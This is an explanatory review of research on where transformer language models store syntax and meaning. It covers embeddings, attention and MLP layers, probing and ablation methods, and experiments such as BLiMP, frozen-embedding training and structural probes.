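# Where syntactic and semantic information is stored in transformer language models

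## What would it mean for a model to store syntax or meaning in one of its parts?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs the probability that each item in its vocabulary comes next. Through training on that one task, such models learn to write grammatical sentences and to respond sensibly to what sentences mean. Whatever produces these abilities forms during training, without anyone programming in the rules of English, and lies somewhere among the model's millions or billions of numerical parameters. Researchers have been trying to find out where since the late 2010s. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax alone.

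Syntax or meaning could be stored in any of the model's main parts, which are the token embeddings, the attention heads and the MLP layers. Researchers mainly use two methods to choose between them. In probing, they train a small classifier to predict a linguistic property from the model's internal vectors. In ablation, they damage a part and record what the model can no longer do well. Neither method gives a clear answer until researchers define "stored in a part" and decide which tests measure grammar and which measure meaning.

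### One sentence through the model

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". The verb has to be "goes" because its subject, "boy", is singular, but the plural noun "keys" right before the verb makes the choice harder. Suppose a decoder-only model, in which each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, has received the first six words and has to supply the seventh.

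The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from its vocabulary. Here each word is one token. The model then looks up a fixed vector for each token, called the token embedding, so "keys" gets the same vector in every sentence. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that all later parts of the model read from and add to.

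Each layer then makes two additions to the stream, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of attention and $f_i^{l}$ the output of the MLP layer. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each part reads it. The two additions happen in order, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) sets out, so the MLP layer reads a stream that already includes what attention has just added.

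Applying the formula repeatedly makes the final vector the sum of the starting embedding and every update from every layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) infers from this that the parts can pass information to each other only through the residual stream. This helps researchers look for where information is stored, because each part's contribution is a separate term that they can delete. But the results can mislead them, because later parts take the sum as input, so deleting one term also changes what those parts compute.

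Attention heads move information between positions. A head's query and key matrices set how much each position counts, and its value and output matrices set what the head copies from there. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), slightly expanded, a head at position $i$ computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

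Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $d_h$ is the width of the head (64 in GPT-2 small), and the softmax turns raw scores into weights that add up to one. At the position of "keys", a head that helps with agreement would put a large weight on "boy" and copy whatever in the vector there marks the noun as singular. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, and the outputs of a layer's heads add up to $a_i^{l}$.

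The MLP layer works on each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that expands it from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix that brings it back to 768. In *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) follow earlier work in calling the rows of the first matrix "keys" and the columns of the second "values", because they view an MLP layer as working like a memory. These are unrelated to the key and value matrices in attention. Many current models have an extra MLP matrix, called the gate, so Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, can choose from seven matrices to damage in each layer: query, key, value and output in attention, and gate, up and down in the MLP.

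After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix (or unembedding matrix). This gives one score per vocabulary item, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model works correctly, "goes" gets a higher probability than "go".

An MLP layer never connects two positions, so the information that "boy" is singular can reach the last position only through attention. But the embedding of "boy" may supply that information, and an MLP layer may use it to make "goes" more likely, so attention's role in moving the information doesn't show that attention is where the model stores grammatical number.

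### How large the parts are

Multiplying out the matrix sizes of GPT-2 small gives a rough budget.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 vocabulary items × 768 | 38.6 million | 31% |
| Attention | 12 layers × 4 matrices of 768 × 768 | 28.3 million | 23% |
| MLP layers | 12 layers × 2 matrices of 768 × 3,072 | 56.6 million | 46% |

The position vectors, biases and normalisation parameters add fewer than a million more. The output matrix adds none, because GPT-2 reuses its embedding table as the output matrix, as most implementations do according to Armengol-Estapé and colleagues. Damage to the table therefore affects both the model's input and its output.

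These counts need careful interpretation. To embed a six-word prompt, the model looks up at most six of the 50,257 rows in its embedding table, but it applies every attention and MLP matrix at every position. The proportions also change with model size. In the largest GPT-2, token embeddings make up about 80 million of roughly 1,558 million parameters, or 5%. Zeroing a tenth of each part in GPT-2 small removes 3.9 million weights from the embeddings but 5.7 million from the MLP layers, so it is not obvious what would count as equal damage.

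### Which tests count as syntax and which as meaning

*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 208 test sets, defines syntax as the structure of sentences and semantics as the meaning of words, and treats morphology, the structure of words, as a separate category. These definitions are too short to settle most cases, so in practice what counts as syntax or semantics in a study depends on which tests it uses.

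Among the tests of syntax, part-of-speech tests require labelling each word, for example as a "singular noun". Dependency tests require identifying the grammatical links between words. In the example sentence, "boy" is the subject of "goes", and "keys" is the object of "holds". Agreement tests usually use minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

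The standard collection of such pairs is BLiMP. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items to generate 1,000 pairs for each of 67 patterns, grouped into 12 broader phenomena. Some sentences are odd ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but the oddity affects both members of a pair equally, so it should not bias the comparison. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence as a whole the higher probability, and guessing scores 50%. Individual human judges agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, and GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, scored 81.5%. In a 2026 review, Graichen and colleagues found that the best transformer matched or beat the human figure in 7 of the 11 categories they compared.

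A BLiMP score measures a model's preferences between paired sentences, and a high score does not establish that the model follows the rule a linguist would write down. Warstadt and colleagues report that GPT-2 got 97% of pairs right when "that" was correct because the clause had no gap for "who" to fill ("Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad"). It got 56% right when the clause had a gap and "who" was correct. A model that had learned a single generalisation about gaps ought to do well on both kinds of pair, whereas a general preference for "that" would produce much the same scores as GPT-2's.

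Tests of meaning include word-similarity tests, which compare the closeness of two words' vectors with people's ratings of how alike the words are. Paraphrase tests require matching sentences that have the same meaning but different wording. Semantic-role tests require identifying the part each phrase plays in an event, such as who holds something and what is held. Unlike grammatical functions, these roles stay the same when a sentence is reworded. "The keys" is the object in "The boy holds the keys" and the subject in "The keys are held by the boy", but in both it names the thing held.

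The two sets of tests differ in how much they depend on context. A fixed lookup table can do well on word similarity without any context, but it can't get agreement right across an intervening noun. If a study finds meaning in the embeddings and syntax in higher layers, some of that difference may come from the choice of tests.

Other tests involve both syntax and semantics. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that are acceptable only in certain contexts. "No one has ever climbed that mountain" is fine, but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (2018) explains that these items must be licensed by a word with negative meaning in the right structural position, so the condition is both semantic and syntactic. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) includes them among its syntactic tests, Warstadt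 and colleagues discuss them under semantics, and Graichen and colleagues put them at the interface of the two.

Papers also differ in how they classify binding, the rules that link a pronoun to the noun it refers to. "Carlos said that Lori helped him" is acceptable, but "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is not. *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks* (2026) classifies this contrast as syntax, but classifies the closely related requirement that "themselves" match "many girls" as morphology. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) uses reflexive pronouns to test syntax, whereas Graichen and colleagues again place binding at the interface.

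Papers disagree even on how to classify the number of a subject noun (singular or plural). In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) grouped the task of predicting it with semantics, because it depends on what the sentence denotes, but acknowledged that the boundary was "somewhat arbitrary". *Probing with Noise* (2022) used the same data and labelled the task morphology. Paraphrase is not always classed as semantics either. The version of Holmes used in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) puts semantic roles under semantics but a paraphrase test with negation and antonyms under reasoning.

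A claim such as "damage here hurts semantics more than syntax" can therefore be true or false depending on which tests are counted as syntax and which as semantics. It is safest to count only part of speech, dependency relations and agreement as syntax, and only word similarity, paraphrase and semantic roles as semantics. Results on polarity items and binding are then reported under their own names.

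### Probing and ablation

To probe a model, a researcher leaves its weights untouched, runs labelled sentences through it, collects the vectors at some layer and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. The score on sentences outside the training set is the result. Lasri and colleagues use the simplest kind, a linear probe, for grammatical number:

$$p(\text{singular} \mid r) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} r + b)$$

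The vector $r$ comes from the model, training sets the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no target noun appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising a list of plural nouns. A probe can also use the vector of a different word in the sentence. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020), for example, tests whether a probe can predict from the verb's vector in "The lawyer betrayed the judge" that the subject is singular. How much a good score proves depends on the probe as well as on the model.

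Zero ablation sets a part's weights, or its output, to zero. Roll and colleagues apply it to weights in graded doses. They multiply each entry of a weight matrix $W$ by a random 0 or 1,

$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1 - s)$$

so that the severity $s$ is the expected fraction of weights lost. They use severities of 25, 50, 75 and 100%. They call the damage a lesion, by analogy with injuries to the brain.

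Mean ablation uses an average instead of zero. Researchers usually replace a part's output with its mean over many texts, which keeps the part's typical contribution to the residual stream and removes whatever was specific to the current sentence. They can also set weights to their mean, which Roll and colleagues did as a check, with qualitatively similar results. The choice of replacement can matter because zeros may push the model into states that never arose in training.

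A degradation profile is a set of curves showing how scores on several tests change as damage to one part of a model increases step by step. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues drew such curves for factual knowledge in OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta. They zeroed growing numbers of the MLP units whose weights were closest to the embedding of "CEO". With 0.1% of units zeroed, accuracy at naming companies' chief executives was 69%. With 2% zeroed, it was 7%, while accuracy on national capitals stayed at 100%. Zeroing a random 2% of units left accuracy on chief executives at 87%. Much of the evidence that the damage was specific comes from the capitals and the random units, because a fall in accuracy on chief executives alone would show only that zeroing units harms the model.

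### Three senses of "stored"

When someone says that part of a model stores a property, they may mean that the property is decodable, so that a probe can recover it from the vectors at that point. Conneau and colleagues use this sense when they write that a successful tense classifier means the network "is storing readable tense information" in its vectors. They may instead mean that the model uses the property as it is encoded there, so that removing it changes the output. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does. Or they may mean that particular weight matrices supply or compute the property. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues use this sense when they look for the parameters that store the names of chief executives.

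Part of the confusion comes from not distinguishing weights from vectors. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but vectors exist only while the model processes a text. The weights therefore cannot store the fact that a particular sentence has a singular subject, but they can store an entry that marks "boy" as singular and the mechanism that passes this information to the verb.

In Lasri and colleagues' experiments on subject number, all three senses of storing diverge. They used BERT, a twelve-layer transformer from Google, released in 2018, that accounts for 30% of the results in the Graichen review. Unlike a decoder-only model, BERT is an encoder with access to the words on both sides, and its task here was to fill in a hidden verb.

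Linear probes recovered a noun's number (singular or plural) almost perfectly at every layer, including layer 0, the bare token embeddings. If "stored" means decodable, number is stored at the noun's position in every layer. This is expected because each layer adds to the residual stream, so information present at the start remains unless a later layer cancels it.

Next the researchers erased number from the noun's vector. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could find number. Erasure at the noun hurt agreement only up to layer 8, while erasure at the position of the hidden verb hurt it only after layer 9. In the last layers, the noun's vector still encoded number in readable form, but the model no longer used it there for this task. The model also relied on a specific encoding of number, since removing from the noun's vector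 the directions that encode number in verbs did not hurt performance.

To find out how the information travelled, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. Blocking only the verb's direct attention to the noun across a range of layers lowered accuracy by around 10 points. Accuracy fell by about 40 points when they stopped every position from attending to the noun, with the largest effect across layers 2 to 8. Much of the information apparently reached the verb through other words. These results suggest that the embedding table supplies the noun's grammatical number and that attention carries it to the verb over about half a dozen layers. They don't show which matrices in those layers copy the information or whether the MLP layers change it along the way.

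## What do the token embeddings hold before any context is added?

A token embedding is the same vector in every sentence, so it can't hold information that depends on the surrounding words. The vector for "keys" can record that the word is a plural noun related to locks, because this is true almost wherever the word appears, but not who is holding the keys in a particular sentence.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) illustrates the limit of token embeddings with "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". The embedding table supplies the same vectors for both sentences in a different order. GPT-2's position vectors also mark whether "dog" comes second or fifth, but only attention can link "dog" to "bit".

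The same limit applies to words with several uses. The embedding of "walk" can record that the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but not which it is in a given sentence. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in six models with 78 words that occur as both. They averaged each word's vectors separately for its noun uses and its verb uses, then split the variation among these averages into parts due to the word, the class and the specific combination of the two, such as "walk" as a verb. The part due to the combination made up less than 1% of the total at the embedding layer and grew in later layers. The same was true when they compared nouns as subjects with nouns as objects.

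A model can often guess who did what without linking the words. Anyone who sees "dog", "bit" and "man" in a random order will assume that the dog did the biting. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) points out that sentences like "man bit dog" are relatively rare, and uses this to explain why language models can do well without word order. Embeddings will therefore get some credit for good guesses on a test of semantic roles built from ordinary sentences.

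### Meaning and grammar in RoBERTa's embeddings

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) examined the embedding table of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model closely based on BERT, without running any of the model's layers. The table has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers. They sorted the rows into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the cluster whose average is nearest, then read through the clusters.

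They set aside 74 clusters of symbols, word fragments or variants of a few specific words, and list 67 of the rest as the clearer cases of shared meaning. One contains words for body parts ("legs", "knee", "neck"), another words for family relations, and another words for smell ("scent", "aroma"). Some clusters contain only adjectives, verbs or adverbs, or only words with the same ending, such as "-ing", "-ed" or "-ly". Clusters can also combine meaning and grammar, as in one of past-tense verbs for unpleasant events ("destroyed", "arrested", "attacked").

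The figure of 67 depends on the two authors' judgement, and a stricter reader might count fewer. Their list includes a cluster of function words ("The", "And", "It") and one of comparative adjectives ("smaller", "bigger", "better"), which look at least as grammatical as semantic. It also includes a cluster of politicians' names, which they acknowledge arguably reflects knowledge about the world rather than word meaning.

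In a second study, they compared the clusters with ratings that people had given to thousands of words on five measures. For each measure they divided the ratings into bands and calculated how probable a cluster's mix of ratings would be if its words were a random draw. If a share $p_j$ of all rated words falls in band $j$, and a cluster has $m$ rated words, of which $C_j$ fall in band $j$, then

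$$P = \frac{m!}{\prod_j C_j!}\,\prod_j p_j^{C_j}$$

They compared this probability with those of 100,000 random sets of the same size, and counted the cluster as sensitive to the measure if its probability was lower than nearly all of theirs (p < 0.00005). One cluster contains negative words like "horrible" and "disgusting". Of its 340 rated words, 79% scored below 4 on a nine-point scale of pleasantness, compared with 18% of all rated words.

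| Measure | What people rated | Sensitive clusters (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Whether the word names something perceptible | 60 |
| Age of acquisition | The age at which people learn the word | 36 |
| Valence | How pleasant the word is | 27 |
| Iconicity | Whether the word's form resembles its meaning, as in "fizzle" | 9 |
| Taboo | How much the word is like a swear word | 6 |

In all, 73 clusters were sensitive to at least one measure. Grindrod and Grindrod discount two of the taboo clusters, which had only one rated word each, and one of the age clusters. They also doubt the iconicity result, because short words tend to score higher, so the clusters may reflect word length.

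The concreteness result is weaker evidence of meaning than its size suggests. A cluster of adverbs in "-ly" would be much less concrete than the vocabulary as a whole, so it could count as sensitive even if its words were grouped only by grammar. Valence is harder to explain by grammar. "Horrible", "terrible", "fantastic" and "amazing" are all adjectives that fit into much the same positions in a sentence, yet k-means put the negative ones in one cluster and the positive ones in another. The embedding table must therefore contain something about their meaning as well as their word class.

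Word meaning can be decoded from RoBERTa's embeddings, but that doesn't show what the model does with it. RoBERTa, like GPT-2, also uses its embedding table as its output matrix. Some of the similarity between rows may therefore exist because it helps the model predict output words, rather than because it helps later layers process input words.

### Agreement between unfamiliar words

Agreement requires much less information from an embedding than this. To predict "goes" rather than "go", a model needs the information that "boy" is singular, but not what a boy is. In ordinary text, however, meaning can also indicate the right verb form. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) uses the example "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", to be continued with "bark" or "barks". Parks don't bark, so a model could match the verb to "dogs" without analyzing the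 sentence's structure.

Nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, remove this shortcut. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava et al., 2018) created them by replacing every content word in a real sentence with a random word of the same class and inflection. The example might become "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy". "Ideas" is still plural, but the meanings of "ideas" and "economy" don't help predict the right form of "bark".

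Gulordava and colleagues tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarises the result: accuracy was high on both kinds of sentence and only slightly lower on the nonce ones. This small drop may overstate how much the networks relied on meaning, because some of their errors may have come from ungrammatical sentences. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), native speakers judged at most 38% of the sentences made by the 2018 method to be grammatical, compared with up to 87% for a newer method that takes the links between words into account.

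Results for transformers are more mixed. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) found that BERT handled nonce versions of simple patterns like "The boy laughs" well, but not nonce versions of patterns in which a noun of the other number comes between subject and verb, as in "The cat that chases the mice runs". *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) combined 200 nouns and 336 verbs with 56 sentence frames in which only the subject could determine the verb's form. BERT often chose the right verb form for noun-verb pairs that had never occurred together in its training text, which suggests that it had learned something like a rule. But it did worse on rare words, as though it had a poor estimate of whether a rare noun was singular or plural. This would be expected if each word's embedding stores its number, since a rare word's embedding is adjusted less often during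 training.

Nonce sentences remove familiar word combinations but keep each word's class and number, so the grammatical information in the embeddings is still there. Agreement in simple sentences remains accurate without the familiar combinations, so it can't depend much on what the words mean. In harder sentences, BERT seems to rely partly on familiar wording.

### Models trained without meaningful embeddings

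Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested whether a model needs meaning in its embeddings by training models that couldn't store it there. Bochkov drew each token in a fixed font, resized the image to a small square (32 × 32 pixels, for example) and converted the pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most. These vectors served as the embeddings and stayed frozen throughout training. The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens, in English alone or with Russian or Chinese. For comparison, Bochkov trained several otherwise identical models with ordinary, trainable embeddings.

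The main pair, two English–Russian models with 0.5 billion parameters, had almost identical loss curves, so they learned to predict text about equally fast and well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29% and the one with trainable embeddings scored 11.37%. Bochkov attributes the difference to "representational interference", the idea that a trainable embedding table has to learn both the form and the meaning of tokens and that these tasks conflict.

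The MMLU scores can't support that explanation, because both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score of 11% suggests trouble producing an answer in the required form more than missing knowledge. Freezing the embeddings didn't reliably help either. Two of Bochkov's frozen models used the vocabulary of the Mistral Nemo model, and they scored between 4% and 16% on each of the 20 subjects Bochkov reports.

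The loss curves are better evidence, but they support a narrower conclusion than Bochkov's claim that meaning is not a property of the embedding matrix at all. One reason is that the output matrix was trainable. Bochkov states this for one of the frozen 0.5-billion-parameter models in *Best demo models*, a set of notes on the released models. The model card *Emergent Semantics* describes a smaller frozen model with an output matrix that was separate from the input embeddings and trained on its own. An output matrix for 131,072 tokens with a width of 1,024 has 134 million parameters. The 0.5-billion-parameter model therefore still had a learned vector for every token at its output.

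The images also contain spelling. Bochkov drew the token "ing" as the letters i, n and g side by side, so tokens that share letters have partly similar images. In English, the last letters of a word often mark its inflection. Resizing blurs this similarity, because the same ending lands in a different place in a longer token, and the frozen vectors clustered mainly by token length. But the vectors probably kept some grammatical information. When Bochkov replaced the images with random noise, the model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

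Most of the tokens were also very short, which is a less obvious problem. Bochkov's own two tokenizers average 1.74 and 2.27 characters per token in English, compared with 4.07 for GPT-2. If a model receives most words in pieces, even a trainable embedding table has few places to store the meaning of a whole word, so freezing it does little harm.

Bochkov has since addressed the last two problems. Several of the models released with *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* use random codes as their frozen vectors, which contain no information about a token's spelling. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) then ran a larger test with an ordinary vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Each token got a unique 16-bit code, essentially its vocabulary number in binary, repeated 128 times to fill the model's width of 2,048. Bochkov trained four variants of this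 design and one model with a learned table, each with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, on 100 billion prediction targets.

| Test | Guessing | Learned table | Four fixed-code models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the likely continuation) | 25% | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
| PIQA (choose the workable way to do an everyday task) | 50% | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | – | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |
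| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 25.3% | 24.7–26.1% |

The fixed-code models learned a good deal of language from inputs that only told tokens apart, but they did worse than the model with a learned table on every test where the models scored well above chance. The large advantage for frozen embeddings on MMLU did not reappear. One of the four variants had an extra layer, which restored about two-thirds of the parameters lost with the table, but it still scored only 52.9% on HellaSwag. The benefit of a learned table therefore seems to come from having a separate adjustable vector for each token, not just from having more parameters.

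Bochkov ran each large configuration only once, so small differences among the four fixed-code models may be due to chance. All five models kept a trainable output matrix. None of these tests separates grammar from meaning the way minimal pairs and word-similarity ratings do, so they don't show whether grammar or meaning suffers more without a learned embedding table.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes the reverse experiment, which trained only the input and output embedding layers and left the attention and MLP layers at their random starting values. Such models can still produce grammatical, though largely nonsensical, text. Random attention heads do mix information between positions, and trained embeddings can evidently use this mixing well enough to produce grammatical text.

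### Semantic roles with fixed and trainable embeddings

Griffiths and Musolesi's main experiment shows that researchers can easily credit a model's layers with something that depends partly on its embeddings. They trained four small decoder-only models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on semantic roles posed as questions. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and "Who took a walk?", a linear probe predicted where the answer starts and ends. They scored the predictions with F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct words on a scale from 0 to 100.

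They froze the attention and MLP layers and trained the probe and the token embeddings. They trained the embeddings because the input contained a marker between question and sentence that the models had never seen used as a separator. As a baseline, they did the same with models whose layers had random weights. The pretrained models scored 12 to 19 points higher, which looks like the amount of role information that pretraining had put into the layers.

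In a stricter version, they held every embedding fixed except that of the separator, and most of the difference disappeared.

| Parameters outside the embeddings | Pretrained minus random, embeddings trainable | Pretrained minus random, embeddings fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 12.1 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 14.3 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 18.1 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 18.6 | 3.6 |

With fixed embeddings, only the differences for the two larger models were statistically significant. The rest of the role information can't have been in the embeddings, because a lookup table can't hold it. The scores suggest instead that new embeddings helped only when trained layers could use them. In the largest model, letting the embeddings change raised the pretrained score from 31.6 to 44.7, but it brought no gain with random layers (28.0 with fixed embeddings, 26.1 with trainable ones). Training on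 the task might, for instance, have changed the vector for "who" so that attention heads that already tracked subjects now carried the answer to where the probe could read it.

The stricter test thus separates what the pretrained layers make readable when given ordinary embeddings from what they can do when their input has been rewritten for the task. The former adds 3 or 4 points in the larger models, but this figure may be too low. Griffiths and Musolesi suspect that a single trainable separator can't carry enough information to specify the task for the smallest models. When they trained separate probes on each layer of the unmodified models, the embeddings scored about 10 points below the later layers at all four sizes. This would be expected if the embeddings allow guesses about roles and the layers add the links between words.

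### Containing meaning and needing it

Grindrod and Grindrod's clusters show that RoBERTa has a store of word meanings at the input, but not that language models require one, as they conclude. Bochkov's models show that a transformer can learn a lot of language without such a store. This is compatible with RoBERTa having one, because ordinary training adjusts every row of the embedding table in whatever way lowers the loss, so meaning will end up there if it helps at all, even if later layers could have supplied it. In Bochkov's 2026 comparison, a learned table raised scores by between 1 and 6 percentage points on the three tests that the models could do.

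Bochkov's fixed-code models never had meaning in their embeddings, so their layers learned to work without it, but a model trained with meaningful embeddings may rely on them. RoBERTa's layers developed together with an embedding table in which "horrible" and "terrible" are close, and they might fail badly if someone scrambled that table. The semantic-role scores suggest that layers can depend heavily on the exact embeddings they receive. To measure that dependence in a trained model, researchers have to damage its own table.

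## In which layers can syntax and meaning be read out?

Because a token embedding can't record who bit whom, that information can only appear in the contextual representations, the vectors that later layers produce after attention has mixed in other words. To find out where it appears, researchers train the same type of probe on each layer's vectors and compare the scores. A high score shows that a property can be decoded from a layer's vectors, but not that the model uses it there.

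### Linear probes

A linear probe for a property with many possible values, such as part of speech, takes a word's vector $h$ at some layer and computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

This extends the probe for grammatical number to many labels. Each label has its own row of weights in $A$ and its own constant in $b$. The probe can predict the labels accurately only if each one corresponds to a direction in the vector space, so that plural nouns, for example, lie further along one direction than other words.

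An MLP probe puts a layer of nonlinear units between the vector and the labels, which lets it pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe can. It also has far more weights to fit. With 45 part-of-speech tags and vectors of 768 numbers, an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 813,000 weights, while a linear probe has about 35,000.

### The structural probe

Syntax includes relations between words as well as properties of single words, such as part of speech. A dependency tree links every word except the root to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether these tree distances match distances between word vectors.

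Vectors hold much besides syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix $B$, which is all that it learns. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training looks for a single $B$ that brings these values close to the tree distances $d_T$ across all training sentences $s$, where $|s|$ is the length of a sentence:

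$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

For a new sentence, the researchers compute the squared distance between every pair of words and take the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total squared distance.

In the sentence "Dogs often bark", the root is "bark", and "dogs" and "often" both depend on it. Suppose some layer gives "dogs" the vector (1, 0, 3), "often" (0, 1, 2) and "bark" (0, 0, 0), and that training has produced a matrix $B$ that keeps the first two numbers of each vector and drops the third.

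| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs – often | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| often – bark | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| dogs – bark | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Before the transformation, the minimum spanning tree links "dogs" to "often" and "often" to "bark", which only repeats the word order. Afterwards, it links both "dogs" and "often" to "bark", which is the correct tree.

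The example also shows why the probe uses squared distances. After the transformation, "bark" is at the corner of a right angle, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the other two words is 1 + 1 = 2. If "bark" had a third dependent, it could lie in another perpendicular direction and all the squared distances would still be exact. This would not work with ordinary distances, because no three points can each be 1 away from a centre and 2 away from each other.

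Real vectors match the trees only approximately. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) found that some of the mismatch is systematic. For instance, prepositions are closer than expected to the words they relate to.

Hewitt and Manning scored the trees by the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction. ELMo, in the table below, is a recurrent model from 2018.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
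|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after a random, untrained layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison because it mixes information between words without having learned anything. The probe still gets almost 60% of links right on it, and 17 points more on ELMo's trained layer, which has the same width. In both versions of BERT, the best layer is a little past the middle. The probe needs only 64 to 128 of the 768 or 1,024 dimensions, so the tree takes up a small part of the vector space.

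Distances in the syntax tree could help with making a verb agree with its subject. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post that accompanies the paper, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In the word order, "store" is much closer to "was" than "chef" is, but in the tree "store" is four links away from "was" and "chef" is one.

Squared distances don't give the direction of a link. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches its depth in the tree. With this probe they identified the root correctly in 90.1% of sentences at layer 16 of BERT-large. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extended the method to the type and direction of links. Researchers still use the original version. For example, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens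 of linear distance* (2026) fits one structural probe at each point along the residual stream and scores each type of grammatical link separately.

### The claim that BERT repeats the classical pipeline

Some older language-processing systems first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, and then worked out semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). In 2019, two groups reported that BERT's layers follow much the same order.

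Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used eight labelling tasks and trained a series of probes for each. The first probe had access only to the token embeddings, the next also had access to layer 1, and so on up to layer 24 of BERT-large. The contribution of layer $\ell$ is the improvement $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ that comes from adding it, and the "expected layer" of a task is the average layer number weighted by these improvements:

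$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell \, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Part of speech could be read out at the earliest layers, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, whereas semantic information was spread over almost all of them.

Individual sentences could depart from this order. In one beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing that got "smoked". The semantic role was readable before the correct entity type, a simpler property that depended on it.

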